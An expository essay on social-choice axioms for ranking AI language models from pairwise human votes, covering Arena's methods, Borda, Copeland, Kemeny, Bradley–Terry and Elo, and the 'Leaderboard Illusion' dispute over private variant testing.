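# Axioms for measuring AI model quality from pairwise human judgments

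## Turning pairwise judgments into a measure of model quality

People often measure the quality of AI language models by comparing them. A judge reads two models' answers to the same prompt and says which is better. After many such judgments, a formula turns the wins and losses into a ranking or a score for each model. The method suits open-ended work, such as drafting a letter or explaining a proof, where no answer key exists and judges would struggle to agree on a numerical score.

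Several reasonable formulas exist, and they can rank the same models differently on the same judgments. Social choice theory, the field that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has examined such formulas since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections. Its main tool is the axiom, a condition that an acceptable formula should meet, such as treating all voters alike. The theory applies to AI evaluation with few changes if judges are treated as voters and models as candidates.

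### From prompt to leaderboard

The most prominent evaluation of this kind is Arena, a free public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which remains much the same in outline. A visitor types any prompt, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor votes for the better answer or, if unsure, presses "tie" or "both are bad", and may continue the conversation for a few turns before deciding. The names appear after the vote. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (November 2026), the site then draws new models for the next response. Votes cast after seeing the names do not affect the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*, so brand loyalty should have little effect.

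Arena does not count every vote. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it caps votes from very common prompts, which removes about a tenth of all submissions. It also filters out conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name, and votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site converts into battles. These votes are biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that answered earlier in the chat. Arena estimates and corrects for both biases in the same fit that produces the scores.

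A public model joins the leaderboard once it has at least 1,000 votes, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard showed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. The 427 models form 90,951 pairs, so an even spread would give each pair only about 100 votes, which is little data when contests are close. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) noted in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-placed model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time.

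People still act on these rankings. Hays and colleagues say that consumers, investors and technology companies, among others, treat arenas as credible and economically relevant evidence of quality. LMArena raised $150 million in January 2026 and sells evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories that build the models.

Since November 2025, Arena has given every model a unique rank, in order of score, and has printed a "rank spread" beside it. The best rank in a model's spread is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In November 2026, the top two text models on Arena had scores of 1526 ± 10 and 1522 ± 5, each with a spread of 1 to 3, and the third, at 1511 ± 6, had a spread of 1 to 8. Hays and colleagues (2026) write that the leaderboard allows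 no ties in rank, which is right for the rank column. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, says that it displays ties when the confidence intervals of two scores overlap, which fits the older display.

Arena counts two models as tied if their spreads overlap, which is a generous definition. The eighth model that month had a spread of 3 to 14, so it counted as tied with the first, although their confidence intervals were about eleven points apart.

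### Counts, margins and kinds of output

Whatever the interface, the votes reduce to a table of *comparison counts*. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times judges preferred model $i$ to model $j$, and let $N_{ij} = n_{ij} + n_{ji}$ be the number of comparisons between the two. A common way to fit in tied votes, which Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe, counts each as half a win and half a loss. The *margin* of $i$ over $j$ is wins minus losses, divided by comparisons:

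$$M_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} - n_{ji}}{N_{ij}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1. Some papers, including *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023), leave out the division. This doesn't change which model wins a pair, but it does change how much weight a pair has when some pairs have far more votes than others.

The following dataset will recur. Judges compare three models, a, b and c, in pairs, with 110 votes on each pair and no ties. They prefer a to b by 66 votes to 44, a to c by 66 to 44, and b to c by 100 to 10. As fractions of the votes on each pair, the margins are 0.2, 0.2 and about 0.82. In total, a has 132 wins, b has 144 and c has 54.

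An *aggregation rule* is a function from comparison data to a verdict on the models. The verdict can be a score for each model, a ranking that gives only their order, a winner set containing the model or models in first place, or a lottery. A lottery assigns each model a probability, such as 70% for one and 30% for another, which can be read as instructions for choosing a model at random or as shares of use. Scores determine a ranking and a ranking determines a winner, but not the reverse. For example, a ranking with b above a does not show whether the gap is large or negligible. Much of social choice theory deals with rankings and winner sets, whereas Arena publishes scores and derives the ranking from them, so an axiom sometimes has to be restated before it applies to a leaderboard.

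### Five rules

The plainest rule averages win rates. A model's *Borda score*, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, is its average win rate against all the other models, with each opponent weighted equally. With $k$ models,

$$B_i = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{n_{ij}}{N_{ij}}$$

In the example, b scores 0.65, a scores 0.60 and c scores 0.25. When every pair has the same number of votes, as here, the scores rank the models by total wins. To reduce the number of comparisons, some evaluations compare every model with one fixed baseline, which keeps a single term of the sum. The results can then depend heavily on the baseline. With c as the baseline, b wins 91% of the time and a wins 60%. With a as the baseline, b and c tie at 40%.

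*Copeland's rule* ignores the size of a victory and counts the opponents that a model beats by majority:

$$C_i = \#\{\,j : n_{ij} > n_{ji}\,\}$$

Many versions add half a point for each tied pair. Model a beats both other models and scores 2, b scores 1, and c scores 0.

*Kemeny's rule* looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. It chooses the ranking $R$ that minimises

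$$\sum_{i \text{ above } j \text{ in } R} n_{ji}$$

The order a, b, c contradicts 44 + 44 + 10 = 98 of the 330 votes. The order b, a, c contradicts 66 + 44 + 10 = 120, and the other four orders contradict even more. Kemeny's rule therefore returns a, b, c. Checking every order is feasible for three models but not for hundreds, since the computation grows with the factorial of the number of alternatives, according to Lanctot and colleagues.

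The rule behind most leaderboards starts from a statistical model. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which Ameli and colleagues trace back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, gives each AI model one strength $\beta$ and makes its chance of winning depend only on the difference in strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

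Fitting it by *maximum likelihood* means choosing the strengths under which the observed votes would have been most probable, that is, the strengths that maximise

$$L(\beta) = \sum_{i \neq j} n_{ij} \log \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j)$$

Adding the same constant to every strength does not change the fit, so one model's strength is set to zero by convention. With a at 0, the example gives b about 0.16 and c about −1.05. A finite solution does not always exist. If a model never loses, for example, raising its strength always improves the fit. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia show that a finite solution exists exactly when, within each group of models connected by comparisons, a chain of wins leads from every model to every other. If there is only one such group, the solution is also unique, apart from the added constant.

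*Elo*, which chess players have used for decades, has the same win curve on a different scale and updates after every game. A player with rating $r_i$ has a predicted chance

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

of beating $j$, and after the game the rating moves to $r_i + K(s - p_{ij})$, where $s$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the step. One unit of Bradley–Terry strength corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so b's lead over a in the example is worth about 28 points. Each update is a small step uphill on the Bradley–Terry likelihood for the latest vote alone, which means that the final ratings depend on the order of the votes as well as on the counts. Suppose two models start at 1000 with $K = 32$ and win one game each. Whichever wins the second game finishes about three points ahead.

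*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes this as both a benefit and a drawback. An online score of this type never converges, so it can track a competitor whose ability changes, while a fit to all the data at once converges to the true strengths if those exist. A fixed version of a language model is not supposed to improve between votes, and Chiang and colleagues wrote that Arena switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry for better statistical estimation.

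On the example, the four rules that depend on the counts alone split evenly:

| Rule | a | b | c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 | b, a, c |
| Bradley–Terry strength | 0 | 0.16 | −1.05 | b, a, c |
| Copeland score | 2 | 1 | 0 | a, b, c |
| Kemeny | – | – | – | a, b, c |

The rules disagree only because of b's landslide win over c. Under Borda and Bradley–Terry, that win makes up for b's narrower loss to a. Copeland's rule counts it as one victory, whatever the margin. Kemeny's rule does use the 100 votes, but both leading candidates for best ranking already place b above c, so those votes cannot help b overtake a.

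### Why Bradley–Terry and Borda agree on balanced data

It is no accident that Borda and Bradley–Terry give the same order here. At the maximum of the likelihood, its slope with respect to each strength is zero. For model $i$ the slope is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} \left[\, n_{ij} - N_{ij}\,\sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j) \,\right]$$

Setting it to zero and writing $W_i$ for the model's total wins gives

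$$W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} N_{ij}\,\sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j)$$

The left side is the number of wins $i$ actually had, and the right side is the number the fitted strengths predict. The fit can be wrong about every pair as long as each model's errors cancel, as they do in the example. The fitted strengths give b a 54% chance against a, but b won only 40% of those votes. They give a a 74% chance against c, when its actual share was 60%, and b a 77% chance against c, when its actual share was 91%. Each prediction is off by 14 percentage points, about three times the expected sampling error for 110 votes, so the Bradley–Terry model describes these judges poorly even at its best fit.

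Now suppose every pair has the same number of votes, $N$. Add $N\sigma(0) = N/2$ to both sides, as if each model had also played itself and drawn on average:

$$W_i + \frac{N}{2} = N \sum_{\text{all } j} \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j)$$

The sum on the right now runs over the same list of strengths for every model $i$, so it is the same increasing function of $\beta_i$ for all of them. A model with more wins must therefore have a higher strength, and two models with equal wins must have equal strengths. The Bradley–Terry ranking is thus the ranking by win totals, which on balanced data is the Borda ranking. This holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. Bradley–Terry scores are still spaced differently from average win rates, but on a balanced leaderboard both put the models in the same order.

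The argument fails when pairs have unequal numbers of votes, because the weights $N_{ij}$ then give each model a different function. Suppose the win rates in the example stay the same, but the site collects ten times as many votes between a and b, so that a leads that pair by 660 to 440. The Borda scores don't change, because they depend only on win rates. But the Bradley–Terry strengths become about 0 for a, −0.33 for b and −1.29 for c, which moves a into first place. The ranking changes only because the site showed one pair more often, which gave that pair more weight in the fit.

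### Weighting votes by how often a pair appears

Unequal counts are normal on a live platform. New models arrive with few votes and old ones retire. Chiang and colleagues also chose pairs on purpose, favouring those where another vote would do most to reduce uncertainty. Arena now typically samples public models uniformly, with adjustments, but the imbalance remains. Its remedy is to divide each vote's contribution to the likelihood by the probability $P$ with which the site sampled that pair:

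$$\max_\beta \; \sum_{\text{votes } t} \frac{1}{P(\text{pair}_t)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_{\text{winner}_t} - \beta_{\text{loser}_t}\right)$$

Votes on rare pairs count for more than votes on common pairs. In the lopsided version of the example, each vote between a and b gets a tenth of the weight of any other vote. All three pairs then have equal total weight, the strengths return to 0, 0.16 and −1.05, and b is first again. In July 2025 Arena introduced what it called an improved scheme, which weights battles inversely to their frequency. LMArena's open-source code for computing the leaderboards, *Arena-Rank*, includes this scheme.

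Arena's policy states that this reweighting keeps the scores "unbiased" however Arena sets the sampling probabilities. They are unbiased as estimates of the strengths that would fit best if every pair of models were equally likely to be compared. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, any mix of pairs that links all the models would lead to the same strengths in the long run, and the weights would affect only the noise. If it does not hold, the fitted strengths depend on the mix of pairs, and a uniform mix leads to the Borda order, as derived above. So a leaderboard that reweights in this way in effect ranks models by an estimate of their average win rate against all the others, and the logistic curve affects only the gaps between scores.

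Arena's actual ranking doesn't match Borda exactly, for two reasons. Weighting can't replace missing votes on pairs that were never compared, such as a model that Arena retired in 2024 and one that appeared in 2026. The corrections for bias also add terms to the win probability that differ from vote to vote, so the cancellation in the derivation no longer holds. I expect the two rankings to be close where most pairs have been compared and less close elsewhere. With the weighting, a few votes on a rare pair can also have a lot of influence, and Arena reported wider confidence intervals after the 2025 change.

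### What an axiom is

An axiom is a condition on how a rule's outputs must behave, usually across different possible datasets. A typical axiom is monotonicity, which requires that adding one vote for a over b to any dataset, with everything else unchanged, never causes a to fall. One can check this by comparing two outputs of the same rule, without knowing which model is really better.

A test of accuracy, by contrast, compares a rule's output with something outside the rule, such as held-out votes, expert opinions, or the true strengths that the researcher set in a simulation. Accuracy depends on the data at hand, and a rule that predicts well this year may do badly on next year's models. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that axioms are valuable for this reason. Maximum likelihood is well justified when the statistical model's assumptions hold, but leaderboards pool votes from many people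 and fit them as though one person with imprecise perception had cast them all. If that assumption fails, a proof that the rule still satisfies an axiom offers some protection against absurd results. The protection is limited, because a rule that ignored the votes and always ranked the models alphabetically would also satisfy monotonicity.

An axiom covers every possible dataset, so showing that a rule satisfies it usually takes a proof. A rule that behaves well on a million votes could still violate the axiom on other data. The algebra above is such a proof, showing that Bradley–Terry and Borda match on all balanced data. One counterexample is enough to show that a rule violates an axiom, and the 330 votes in the example show that Bradley–Terry can fail to rank first a model that beats every rival by majority.

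Many axioms compare a rule's results on two datasets, so a single published leaderboard cannot test them. The researcher has to construct the second dataset, for instance by deleting some votes, splitting the judges into groups or entering the same model twice, and then run the rule again. A counterexample shows only that a rule can violate an axiom. Finding out how often it does so in practice requires data from real judges and real models, and two rules that both violate an axiom may do so at very different rates.

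The word "consistency" has several unrelated meanings in the literature. In statistics, a consistent estimator approaches the true value as data accumulate. In social choice theory, *Condorcet consistency* means that the rule picks the model that a majority prefers to each other model, if such a model exists. *Pairwise majority consistency* means that if all the majority preferences fit one ranking, the rule returns that ranking. Lanctot and colleagues also use "clone consistency" for rankings that do not change when near-duplicates are added, and "population consistency" for a property that many social choice theorists call just "consistency". We use its less ambiguous name here, *reinforcement*: if two separate groups of judges agree on some winners, exactly those models win when the groups merge.

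## Equal treatment of judges and of models

Elections take two symmetry axioms for granted. *Anonymity* requires that swapping the judges changes nothing: if two people trade all their votes, the result stays the same. *Neutrality* requires that renaming the models only renames the result. If every vote for a becomes a vote for b and the reverse, a and b trade places and nothing else moves. In symbols, a rule $F$ is anonymous and neutral if

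$$F(\pi D) = F(D) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(\tau D) = \tau F(D)$$

for every dataset $D$, every reshuffling $\pi$ of the judges and every renaming $\tau$ of the models. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) gives the same definitions for voters who rank all the alternatives.

Anonymity and neutrality are both weak conditions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that a rule can treat everyone equally by ignoring everyone. A rule that always ranks models alphabetically is anonymous but not neutral, and a rule that always declares a tie is both anonymous and neutral.

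Together, though, the two axioms do force some ties. Suppose judges prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each by 60 votes to 40. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a gives back the same counts with different judges behind them, so an anonymous and neutral rule has to put all three models level. Anyone who wants a strict order here must get it from something other than the votes, such as release dates. (With only two models, adding a requirement that extra votes help leaves majority rule alone, which is May's theorem, a subject for the next section.)

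### Votes, people and prompts

In an election each voter has one ballot, so treating voters alike gives them equal influence. On an evaluation site, one visitor may vote once and another 300 times. Counting every vote equally still satisfies anonymity, since swapping the two visitors' identities wouldn't change the result, but it gives the frequent visitor 300 times the influence. "Equal treatment" could therefore mean equal weight per vote, per person or per prompt.

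These can conflict. In the running example, a gets 66 of the 110 votes between a and b, and b gets 44. Suppose two enthusiasts cast 30 votes each, all for a and each on a different prompt. Another 50 people vote once each, 6 for a and 44 for b. Of the 44 who prefer b, 40 type the same riddle. The other ten people all use different prompts.

| Equal weight per | For a | For b | a's share |
|---|---|---|---|
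| Vote | 66 | 44 | 60% |
| Person | 8 | 44 | 15% |
| Prompt | 66 | 5 | 93% |

Weighting by person reverses the result. If the results for the other two pairs don't change, b now beats both rivals by majority, and Copeland's and Kemeny's rules rank b first instead of a. Which weighting is right depends on what the ranking is for. A company that pays for every request might count votes, since heavy users send more requests. One that wants as many satisfied customers as possible should count people, and a researcher interested in the range of tasks a model handles should count prompts. Arena mostly counts votes, but the cap described earlier, which applies to its most frequent 0.5% of prompts, moves it somewhat towards counting prompts.

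How much this matters in practice depends on how concentrated the voting is. Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, fewer than three each on average, but a few people could still have cast many of them. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives more detail for Showdown, a leaderboard built from comparisons inside the company's own chat application. About 60% of participants took part in three or fewer battles, and people with fewer than 20 battles accounted for 95.3% of the activity. Weighting by person would probably change little on Showdown.

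*3D Arena* (2025) reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users of a site for comparing generated 3D objects. The median user cast 8 votes, and only 3.7% of users cast more than 50. The paper describes this as broad engagement with few "super voters", but those 3.7% must have cast at least an eighth of all votes and could have cast as much as two thirds, given the published figures.

Weighting by person also requires knowing which judgments came from the same person. Scale AI verifies its users and allows each of them only one account. On a site without such checks, someone could gain influence by posing as many people.

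Some votes are careless. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes an experiment on 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes in which making 10% of them random could move two of three models by five places. Arena responds to this problem with a filter that gives arbitrary voters zero weight. The filter is still anonymous in the formal sense, because it depends on how people vote, not who they are.

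### Elo and the order of votes

Because Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes, sequential Elo breaks anonymity even when each judge votes only once. Let a and b start at 1500 with $K = 32$, and let one judge prefer a and another prefer b. If the judge who prefers a votes first, a rises to 1516 and b falls to 1484. The formula now gives b a 45.4% chance of winning the next vote, so b's win is worth $32 \times (1 - 0.454) \approx 17.5$ points. Model a ends near 1498.5 and b near 1501.5. If the two judges swap places, a ends up ahead, even though the models and the judges' opinions are the same.

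A smaller step makes the final gap much smaller, under 0.05 points with $K = 4$, but ratings then take many more games to reach the right level. Another remedy is to shuffle the votes many times and average the results, as *Elo Uncovered* (2023) does with sequences of 1,000 games. The averaged ratings are approximately anonymous, and would be exactly so if the average covered every possible order.

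A batch Bradley–Terry fit doesn't depend on the order of the votes, because its log-likelihood is a sum with one term of the same form for each vote. If the only votes are one win for each of two models, the fit gives them equal strengths. *Differential Voting* (2026) uses the same argument to show that a rule is anonymous if it minimises an average loss with the same loss function for every vote. Arena's reweighting preserves anonymity because a vote's weight depends on the pair of models, not on the judge.

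Elo can still predict well despite breaking anonymity. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) fitted Elo and Bradley–Terry to three quarters of a Chatbot Arena dataset with 57 models and 244,978 votes, then predicted the rest. Elo's F1 score, a measure of how well it picked winners, was 0.90 and Bradley–Terry's was 0.82, a gap they attribute to the uneven number of votes per model. On a second, balanced dataset, both scored 0.87.

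### Win rates against one baseline

Elo is at least neutral if all models start with the same rating, but a win rate against a baseline chosen by name is not. Suppose the rule compares every model with c. In the running example, b scores 91% and a scores 60%. If we swap the names of a and c throughout the data, neutrality requires b to keep its 91% and the model formerly called a to keep its 60%. But the rule now uses the model formerly called a as the baseline, so b and the model formerly called c both score 40%.

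Scale AI also singles out a model by name when it sets Llama 4 Maverick's Bradley–Terry score to 1000, but this is harmless because it only fixes the arbitrary constant in the scores.

Automatic benchmarks, which use a language model as the judge, often compare every model with one fixed baseline. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4-Turbo. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared all pairs of 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts and found that the ranking changed with the baseline. They found no cycles in the overall win rates, so the baseline can matter even when the majority preferences form a consistent order. Comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the Kendall rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 82.1% to 86.3%. On balanced data that fit gives the Borda order, so in effect they ranked each model by its average result against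 all opponents instead of its result against one.

The choice of baseline can affect the ranking considerably. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of 22 models as the baseline on 750 prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the resulting rankings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 with the ranking from all pairs, and 0.32 to 0.58 with Arena's human ranking. The worst baseline on both measures was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, and those comparisons do not show which of the other models is better.

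They recommend using a middling model as the baseline when comparing all pairs costs too much. Choosing the baseline by performance, for example by taking the median model in a pilot round, would also restore neutrality, because the choice would no longer depend on a model's name.

### Which models appear, and which scores come out

A Bradley–Terry fit treats the counts it is given neutrally, but unequal treatment can still enter earlier, when a site decides which models to show, or later, when a company decides which of its models to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Chatbot Arena of both. They combined several datasets covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models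 who had made them, a method they acknowledge is rough. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that before the release of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on the site, Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none. The conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then published one model, which ranked second.

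LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies any favouritism. LMArena wrote that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The policy was formally neutral because it was open to everyone, but LMArena also promised to state explicitly in future that providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that a small laboratory reading the old policy could easily have missed this.

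The two sides disagree most about how much a company gains by testing many variants and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the text. LMArena replied that these numbers depend on an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

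These estimates combine luck with real differences between variants. If the variants are equally good and each score has standard error $s$, the best score will be too high by about $0.56s$ on average for two variants, $1.5s$ for ten and $2.2s$ for fifty. With 3,000 votes in close contests, $s$ is about 6 points, so the gain from fifty variants is about 14 points, close to LMArena's figure. But some variants really are better with Arena's voters, and new votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this good, since a benchmark should help companies find their best model. It's less good if the variant wins by appealing to voters in ways that don't matter elsewhere.

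Eleven points isn't negligible either. It was the gap between second and third place on the text leaderboard in November 2026.

Singh and colleagues also tried it for real. They submitted the same Cohere model twice, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, which is true, but this is exactly the noise that a company can exploit by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about two standard errors, so some of it is probably real. (A company may also gain by *listing* several near-copies, a separate problem that belongs with duplicate models.)

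Singh and colleagues found that individual Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users. If so, this sampling rule is neutral, because renaming the models would not change which ones get the extra battles. It still gives the leading companies more user prompts to learn from. OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of the data.

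LMArena also objected to the figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The dispute seems to be about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only open weights, which add up to 38.6%.

To test whether the extra data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on three mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. Its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. That objection is fair regarding the size of the gain, but the experiment still makes it plausible that a company can train for Arena without improving the model in general.

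The last complaint was about the removal of models. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

The software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's first public replies missed the main point. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025), he asked for a footnote beside each top model listing how many variants its maker had tested and the other variants' scores. The Llama 4 launch had already shown why such disclosure matters. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it entered was customised for human preference.

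Arena has since fixed part of this. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models in June 2025. The July 2025 reweighting removed much of the effect of unequal sampling on scores, but it did not change who gets the data. Since September 2025, a model that its maker tested privately carries a "preliminary" tag until it has enough votes cast after its release. These new votes correct for luck reasonably well. If a model's first 1,000 votes put it 15 points too high, 3,000 new votes would reduce the error to about 4 points, even if the old votes stay in the fit.

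But companies can still test many variants and publish one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, sets no fixed limit on variants, lets companies withdraw an unreleased model, and provides for private results only. Singh and colleagues had asked for a cap on variants, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published. Arena has also weakened its commitment on data, from releasing all the votes behind the public leaderboard in its 2025 policy to releasing only a fraction of the data in its 2026 policy.

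### Adjusting for length and style

Some departures from equal weight are deliberate. Judges tend to prefer long, well-formatted answers, and in August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction. They added style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma \cdot z)$$

Here $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ holds the weight of each difference. The fit estimates these weights along with the strengths. For length, the difference is $(\ell_i - \ell_j)/(\ell_i + \ell_j)$, where $\ell$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in an answer. Twenty extra tokens therefore change this difference much more when the answers are short than when they are long. The other style features are headers, bold text and lists.

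Length mattered most. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and tone to the correction, which lowered Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick.

The correction satisfies both axioms, since the same $\gamma$ applies to every judge and every model. However, wins no longer count equally. A win with a much longer answer raises a model's strength less than a win with a shorter one, so comparison counts alone no longer determine the scores.

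Adjusting a ranking for length and formatting makes sense if judges are wrong to prefer them, or if the ranking is supposed to measure something else, such as correctness. It makes less sense for someone who wants to know which model people will like in its default style. The adjustment removes part of the opinion of judges who sincerely find a formatted answer more useful. Length can also accompany quality. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. They can't separate the effects of length and quality with their data, and they propose randomised trials to do so.

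Scale AI's leaderboard shows how hard it can be to choose which features to correct for. It corrects for loading time as well, because its users preferred slower answers. That correction alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second place to seventh. The correction removes a bias if users just take a long wait as a sign of care, but if the model used the time to produce a better answer, the correction removes some of the quality the leaderboard is meant to measure.

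### Expert panels

Restricting the vote to experts breaks anonymity, because swapping an expert with an outsider can change the result. The restriction is easiest to justify when a question has a right answer that most people can't check. If judges err independently, and each is right with a known probability $p$, the ideal rule weights each vote in proportion to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. An expert who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five people who are right 60% of the time, but not six. Even here, the ideal rule still gives the others some weight.

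The case for relying on experts is weaker for everyday prompts. *VisionArena* (2024) compares users' votes on questions about images with the opinions of experts, who were PhD students. Leaving out ties, users agreed with the experts 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. The two groups' rankings had a correlation of 0.87. An expert panel adds little if its members agree with one another only slightly more often than they agree with the public, although specialists judging questions in their own field might do better.

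Experts are also scarce, so relying on them means fewer votes and more noise. The Arena Expert leaderboard selects difficult prompts instead of expert judges, so it does not weight all prompts equally. It keeps 5.5% of prompts. If it keeps a similar share of votes, its confidence intervals will be about four times as wide as those for the full data, a serious drawback when the leading models are only a few points apart.

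## Unanimity and responsiveness to votes

A rule can treat all judges and all models alike and still ignore the votes. Pareto efficiency and monotonicity require that if votes change a ranking, they change it in the direction the judges voted. Positive responsiveness also requires a single vote to break a tie.

### Pareto efficiency

In an election, Pareto efficiency means that if every voter prefers a to b, then a ranks above b. Leaderboard judges compare only some pairs, so the condition needs a version based on comparison counts. The simplest version is that if a has beaten b and b has never beaten a, then a must score at least as high as b.

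That condition is too strong. Noothigattu and colleagues give a dataset in which a beats b 100 times, b beats c once and c beats a once. The condition would require a to score at least as high as b, b as high as c, and c as high as a, so all three would need equal scores despite the 100 votes for a over b. Bradley–Terry instead assigns a strength of 0 to a, about −2.34 to c and about −4.69 to b. This ranking goes against both single votes, which seems right.

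Their workable definition uses each model's whole record. Say that a *dominates* b if a wins their head-to-head and, against every other model $x$, has more wins and fewer losses than b:

$$n_{ab} > n_{ba}, \qquad n_{ax} > n_{bx}, \qquad n_{xa} < n_{xb}$$

Pareto efficiency then requires a to score at least as high as b. This reflects unanimity because if every judge privately rates a above b and votes often enough on every pair, a will almost certainly dominate b in the pooled counts. In the running example, a dominates c but not b, because b has more wins over c than a has. The axiom therefore doesn't determine the order of a and b, the one pair that the rules rank differently.

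Maximum likelihood satisfies this axiom, and the proof is short. Suppose a dominates b but the fit gives b the higher strength. Swap the two strengths and leave the others alone. The log-likelihood of the wins over $x$ changes by

$$(n_{ax} - n_{bx})\,\big[\log\sigma(\beta_b - \beta_x) - \log\sigma(\beta_a - \beta_x)\big]$$

The first factor is positive because a dominates b, and the second because b had the higher strength. The losses to $x$ and the votes between a and b give similar gains, and nothing else changes. The swapped strengths therefore fit better, which contradicts the assumption that the original ones fit best. The argument works for any win curve that rises with the difference in strength.

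But the definition uses raw counts, and a site that shows a much more often than b will usually record both more wins and more losses for a, so neither model dominates. An unweighted Bradley–Terry fit can violate the axiom even when it is restated in win rates. Suppose x beats y by 900 votes to 100. Model a wins 60% of its votes against each of x, y and b, while b wins only half of its votes against each of x and y. But a has 1,000 votes against y and 10 against each of the others, and b has 1,000 against x and 10 against y. The fit then puts b about 1.6 above a, an 83% chance of beating it, because most of a's votes are against the weak model y and most of b's are against the strong model x. Giving every pair equal total weight ranks a above b.

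The theorem also doesn't cover the style-controlled leaderboards that LMArena's code produces. If a beats every rival more often than b does, but only with much longer answers, the corrected scores can rank b above a. The swap also fails when a model's score must be a fixed function of a few features. A simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the resulting violations.

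### Monotonicity

Noothigattu and colleagues strengthen the basic monotonicity axiom: extra votes for a over b must not lower a, or raise b, relative to *any* model. Writing $\hat\beta$ for the old strengths and $\tilde\beta$ for the new ones,

$$\tilde\beta_a - \tilde\beta_x \ge \hat\beta_a - \hat\beta_x \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde\beta_b - \tilde\beta_x \le \hat\beta_b - \hat\beta_x \quad \text{for every } x$$

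A judge who compares a with b can therefore be sure that the answer won't backfire on the model they preferred.

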